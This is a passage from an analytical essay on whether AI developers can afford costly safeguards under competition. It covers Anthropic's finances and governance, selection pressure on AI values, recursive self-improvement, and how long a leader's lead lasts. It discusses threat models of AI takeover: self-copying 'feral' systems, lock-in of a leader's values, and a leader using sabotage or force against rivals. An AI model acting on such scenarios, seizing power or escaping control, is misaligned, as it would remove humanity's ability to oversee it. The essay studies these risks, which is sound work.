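The pauses probably explain neither figure. They stopped work on models that were not yet on sale, so any loss would show up months later, when a new model arrived late or turned out weaker. Meanwhile, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models and worries about how long it kept their data, and he mentions a possible summer lull. Both companies paused, so neither shows what would have happened without a pause. The two OpenAI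 figures may also measure different things, because one is a run rate (recent sales projected over a year) and the other counts recurring revenue.

The stock market is also a poor guide. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so Tech Trenches can't determine how much of the rise came from the essay.

These accounts are more useful for judging whether Anthropic can afford its safeguards. Mowshowitz explains that about $72 billion of its reported $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year came from revaluing notes and similar liabilities as the company's value rose. He puts its cash flow at a positive $3.9 billion and its cash at $131 billion. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%. If running the models took half of its revenue, a safeguard that added 5% to running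 costs would take about $0.4 billion a quarter. Anthropic can clearly pay that, but like the incumbent whose network was worth 15 to each customer, it could earn more by dropping the safeguard, which would raise its operating profit by about a fifth.

### Who decides to keep paying

Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge in February, just before the fastest growth in the table, and accepted a six-week delay in November, even after its growth had slowed and OpenAI had released a strong competitor. We would expect the reverse order if a strong commercial position made a firm keep its costly commitments. But two decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and revenue is a poor measure of how secure a lead in capability is.

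The motive to spend on safety therefore has to come from something other than the market. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board and whose members have no financial interest in the company. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This largely removes the investor pressure that Blume and Easley describe, because outside shareholders can't outvote the founders. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors therefore can't force Anthropic to cut its safety spending as long as the founders want to continue it.

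A developer may want the lead so that it can influence other companies' safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He hopes other companies will copy its safeguards, and says they take an interest in a practice once a few job candidates have cited it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. He says this works better from the front, but still works to some extent from behind. A firm that believes it can do good only by leading can use its own values to justify dropping any safeguard that threatens the lead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's list of the company's conduct that includes the remark "you can't do safety from second place" and version 3.0 of the scaling policy.

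Amodei's concession that a developer in second place keeps some influence weakens that argument considerably. If a developer can still set an example from behind, it can accept losing some of its lead for a safeguard. How much depends on how much influence it thinks it would lose with each week of delay, and Anthropic has published no estimate of that loss.

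## Could the first advanced AI keep costly values?

So far, people at AI companies have decided how much of a lead to give up for a safeguard. AI systems may eventually do most of the research that produces their successors, and each new system's values would then depend partly on the system before it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this could raise the risk of humans losing control. A developer's lead might also start to grow by itself. The developer in front at that point could then stay there, with whatever values its system held.

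### Competitors that only want to grow

Suppose two investment funds each earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything. The other gives a tenth of its earnings to a cause its managers care about, so it grows at 9%. If they start at the same size, the first fund is 2.5 times as large after a century and over 9,000 times as large after a thousand years. The donations are a value overhead that never ends. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that competition among advanced AI systems could work like this.

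Carlsmith separates this problem from ordinary races. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement helps both. "Locust-like" systems, by contrast, want only to grow and consume resources, and one might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next slightly sooner. Nobody can offer it a deal to stop, because burning resources is what it wants. He thinks the best futures would probably require limits on this kind of competition, though he finds the power needed to enforce them frightening. Today's AI companies are much closer to the arms race. They want profit or influence and could have both at a slower pace, so an agreement among them is at least possible.

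The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks reached a similar conclusion in 2023 without assuming that any system wants growth for its own sake. Natural selection needs only variation, differences in success, and offspring that resemble their parents, and he argued that AI systems meet all three conditions. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it, the second AI has every option the first has and more, so it will tend to do better. Other companies would then copy it, and after many generations few systems would follow the strict rule.

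Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions and has produced many meek, obedient animals. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack people, and AI developers likewise decide which systems to release, change or scrap. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, and engineers redesign systems in large steps. Both practices weaken the slow build-up of traits that natural selection depends on.

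They don't claim that this makes AI safe. People have bred fighting dogs too, and an army could select its AI for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks about systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

Boudry and Friederich's reply is a good answer to the claim that competition must produce selfish machines. It gives less reason to expect costly values to survive, because a breeder who wants a cheaper product will breed out whatever makes it expensive. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, other risky technologies that companies have developed under competition. But an airline loses passengers when its plane crashes, while a safeguard against biological weapons mostly protects people who aren't the AI company's customers.

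### Postponing the cost

The generous fund could reinvest everything for a century and then give its money away, without ever falling behind. Paul Christiano generalises this in his *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is that a system with good values can copy whatever a system with bad values does to gain influence, and use the influence for its own ends afterwards. If he is right, competition determines how systems gather resources and their values affect only how they use them, so the leader could hold any values without falling behind.

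An AI can wait to act on a value that only requires spending. It can't postpone honesty, because an AI that lies now and plans to be honest later has already given up the value. Protecting people from biological weapons can't wait either. Carlsmith gives similar exceptions, such as the need to keep fragile humans alive during the contest. Most of the safeguards that AI developers pay for today can't be postponed either.

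Critics of the assumption add that an AI that respects its user's judgement also inherits the user's mistakes. A chess player who lets a computer make only the moves he understands will lose to one who plays whatever the computer suggests. Christiano answers that the AI should follow what its user would want after reflection, and that other AI systems could help people judge strategies too complex to assess unaided, though people would then have to trust those systems.

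The fund's plan also fails if its managers a century from now no longer care about the cause. An AI system that designs its successor has the same problem. It must check that the successor shares its values, while a rival that doesn't care what values its successors have can skip the check. If a new generation takes nine weeks to build and one week to check, the check slows progress by 10%. If AI researchers cut the building time to one week and the check still takes a week, the check slows progress by half. Keeping values therefore slows progress more as research speeds up, unless checking speeds up as well.

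Competition would probably favour some checking, but less than a system devoted to its values would choose. It needn't favour the most careless system, because a system that never checks may soon have successors that share nothing with it.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman are more confident that values could last. A computer can store a detailed description of its goals exactly, compare copies and correct any errors. They argue that this could let an institution run by advanced AI pursue the same values for millions of years. This seems right for copies of a single system. But a successor with a new design might interpret the description differently, even if the text is copied exactly.

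### Values that competition rewards

Competition may also create values. In a keynote in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that fierce competition produced human kindness, friendship and anger at cheats, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. He thinks *slack*, meaning freedom from competitive pressure, is the greater danger, because without pressure values drift at random, mostly towards things that nobody would want.

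Honesty is one value whose overhead could fall this way. Suppose a lie earns an AI negotiator an extra 10 on one deal, but the cheated partner's distrust then costs it 1 on every later deal. The lie loses money if more than ten deals follow, so a negotiator that refuses to lie does better in a long relationship.

Millidge lists the conditions the argument depends on. The competitors must have roughly equal power, be able to gain from trade, and remember how others behaved. They must also lack the computing power to work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, since otherwise they would have no use for a general rule against it.

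Several people who commented on the talk objected that AI systems might trust and help one another without including humans. This is a serious gap because competition of this kind rewards values that a trading partner notices and cares about, so it doesn't reward protecting outsiders unless the partners insist on it.

Millidge also doubts that one system would take everything. Ocean plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, but many kinds survive. He explains this partly by *frequency-dependent selection*. When one species becomes common, others specialise in exploiting or resisting it, and its advantage shrinks. A shrinking advantage corresponds to p below 1 in the growth law, where a competitor with an overhead keeps part of the market. He accepts that his argument fails if one system becomes more powerful than all the others together, but he thinks this is unlikely because in most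 activities each extra unit of intelligence would bring less benefit than the one before.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

AI research could be an exception to diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training computers. The paper, by economists at METR and several universities, examines two feedback loops. In one, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

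Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up research by 0.5% through the loop of past discoveries. It also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up research by 0.8%, so the AI loop adds 0.4%. The total is 0.9%, which is below 1%, so the percentage growth rate slowly falls. If each 1% of extra capability sped up research by 1.2% instead, the AI loop would add 0.6%, the total would be 1.1%, and the percentage growth rate would rise. This total has the same role as p in the growth law, with the same threshold of 1.

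Economists have found that the loop of past discoveries is, by itself, well below the threshold in industries from farming to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar results for software and AI from Erdil and colleagues in 2024 and from Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, in 2025. These results don't show what happens when AI does the research and the second loop strengthens.

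To estimate the combined effect, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability with an index from Epoch AI. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents came out. That is roughly three-fifths of what is needed, though they see signs that the effect is getting stronger.

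This estimate is rough because engineers can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them. Two of the nine authors called the calibration "very loose" in a note METR (2026) published in July. They wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. If AI did nine-tenths of research work instantly and people still did the other tenth at their old speed, research would go at most ten times faster. Experiments also need computer chips, and training needs data. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the money AI earns can pay for more of both. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, add that widespread use of AI could greatly boost other technologies and production.

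Outsiders may not notice when the threshold is crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one for a disease. If the number is 0.8, an improvement of 1 leads to a further 0.8 in the next development cycle, 0.64 in the one after, and so on, so the gains shrink toward zero and add up to 5. If it is 1.1, the gains grow with every cycle, but slowly at first. According to the paper, AI research could therefore cross the threshold of 1 before any acceleration became visible, and progress can also be fast without crossing it.

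A fixed lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability if each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If instead the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader is 1.5 times as capable after six months, twice as capable after nine, and three times as capable after ten and a half.

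### How much slowing a lead can cover

Whether the leader crosses an important threshold first depends on its lead in months. Suppose it would need T months to reach some decisive capability, such as AI that can do all AI research, and its value overhead slows its progress by a fraction o. It then needs T/(1 − o) months. A leaner rival that is L months behind needs T + L months. The leader arrives first if

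L > T × o/(1 − o)

With T at 24 months, the lead must be more than 1.3 months for a slowdown of 5%, 2.7 months for 10%, and 10.3 months for 30%. The formula holds whether or not research is accelerating, provided the overhead slows the leader by the same fraction at every level of capability. Acceleration helps the leader by shortening T. If the decisive capability is 12 months away, the lead must be more than 1.3 months for a 10% slowdown.

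The next table turns the formula round and shows the largest slowdown that some observed leads would cover.

| Lead | Length in months | Largest slowdown, 24 months to go | Largest slowdown, 12 months to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lead in AI capability | 1.6 | 6% | 12% |
| Best closed model over best open one, science test, early 2025 | 3 | 11% | 20% |
| American over Chinese developers, Amodei's lower figure | 6 | 20% | 33% |
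| American over Chinese developers, Amodei's higher figure | 12 | 33% | 50% |

By this reckoning, an American leader could accept a 10% slowdown and still beat its Chinese competitors. It would lose to the next American developer if that developer had no overhead. But the nearest rivals also spend money on safety, and only the difference in overhead matters. If the leader's overhead slows it by 10% and the rival's by 6%, the leader needs a lead of about 1.1 months, which is less than the median lead.

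The slowdown can differ from the extra cost. A screening classifier that slowed research by 1% would require a lead of only about a week. But a developer that pays for its research out of a thin profit margin would need a lead of 16 months if its research slowed by 40%, as growth did in the earlier example of a firm with a 20% margin.

A fixed delay slows a developer by a larger percentage as research speeds up. Suppose a developer stops all research for 14 days after each new model. This slows the developer by 7% if each model takes 180 days to build, and by 32% if each takes 30 days. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait slows research less than this, because the company can keep using its older models for research.

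A leader can spend more on safeguards if it only has to match its rival's costs today. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. At that pace, a rival seven weeks behind needs about 13% more computing for the same result, so safeguards could raise the leader's costs by about 13% before they matched the rival's. That is about twice the 6% slowdown in the table, because a slowdown also shrinks the lead.

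All these figures rest on a guess at T. Nobody knows how far off a decisive capability is, or whether a single one exists. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between skill at AI research and broader skills that matter to the economy, and research skill could improve rapidly without the broader skills doing so. In that case, the first developer to automate its research might not gain a decisive advantage.

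### How copying shortens a lead

The formula also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, published methods, former employees and distillation all help a follower catch up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and has a 10% slowdown. Without copying, its lead is more than twice the 2.7 months it needs. If copying makes the rival 25% faster whenever it is behind, the rival catches up after about 17 months, well before the leader reaches its goal. If copying doubles the rival's speed, it catches up in five and a half months.

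A rival can catch up with the leader by copying it, but it can't get ahead that way because there is nothing left to copy. It then passes the leader only because it lacks the leader's overhead. A leader with no overhead could lose its lead but would still be among the front-runners.

If a rival finds a cheaper way to train models, the leader can usually copy it and keep its safeguards. This supports Christiano's assumption as well as Boudry and Friederich's point that borrowing weakens selection. But the leader can't copy methods that its values forbid, such as removing a screening step.

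A developer can protect its lead by keeping its best model for its own researchers, because rivals can't train on answers they never see, but it gives up the revenue from selling that model. This lead wouldn't appear in public tests, so the table may understate some developers' leads. If someone stole the model itself, the lead would disappear at once.

### What the first arrival would still have to do

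Even if the incumbent wins the race, a rival seven weeks behind reaches the same capability seven weeks later unless something stops it. The incumbent could try to grow so fast in the meantime that the rival no longer matters, which requires returns above the threshold and no serious bottleneck. It could also try to stop the rival by force, sabotage or purchase, or get governments and other developers to agree on rules that bind everyone.

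The costly values that slow an AI down would probably also forbid it to use force or sabotage, such as breaking into a rival's computers. Systems without those values could use these methods, so the systems whose values we would least want locked in may find it easiest to lock in a lead.

Being the strongest competitor isn't enough either. Millidge distinguishes a system more powerful than any single rival from one more powerful than all its rivals combined. A leader with 40% of the world's computing power is stronger than any single rival, but the other 60% can combine against it. He argues that empires stopped growing because rulers such as the pharaohs couldn't trust their generals, and that an AI that sends out copies of itself might not have that problem. But he also compares such an AI to a body, and cancer begins when a few cells start to reproduce for themselves, which suggests that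 the copies might stop cooperating too.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could hold its values for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Their argument applies only after someone has won that agreement, and a developer with a lead of a few weeks in AI research would be far from having it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, the writer Holden Karnofsky says that one of the weakest points in his case for the importance of this century is the idea that advanced AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. He calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

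This is the weakest step because no one has evidence about it. Economists can measure how fast algorithms improve and how long leads last, but no country or company has ever held a lead that nobody else could challenge. Millidge's worry about slack would apply to such a leader, because no competitor would punish it for abandoning its values. Everyone else would depend on how well it had checked its successors.

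With an agreement on common rules, the leader would have to stay ahead only until its rivals bore the same cost. The rules would have to cover every developer close enough to overtake it, and seven weeks is very little time to negotiate them.
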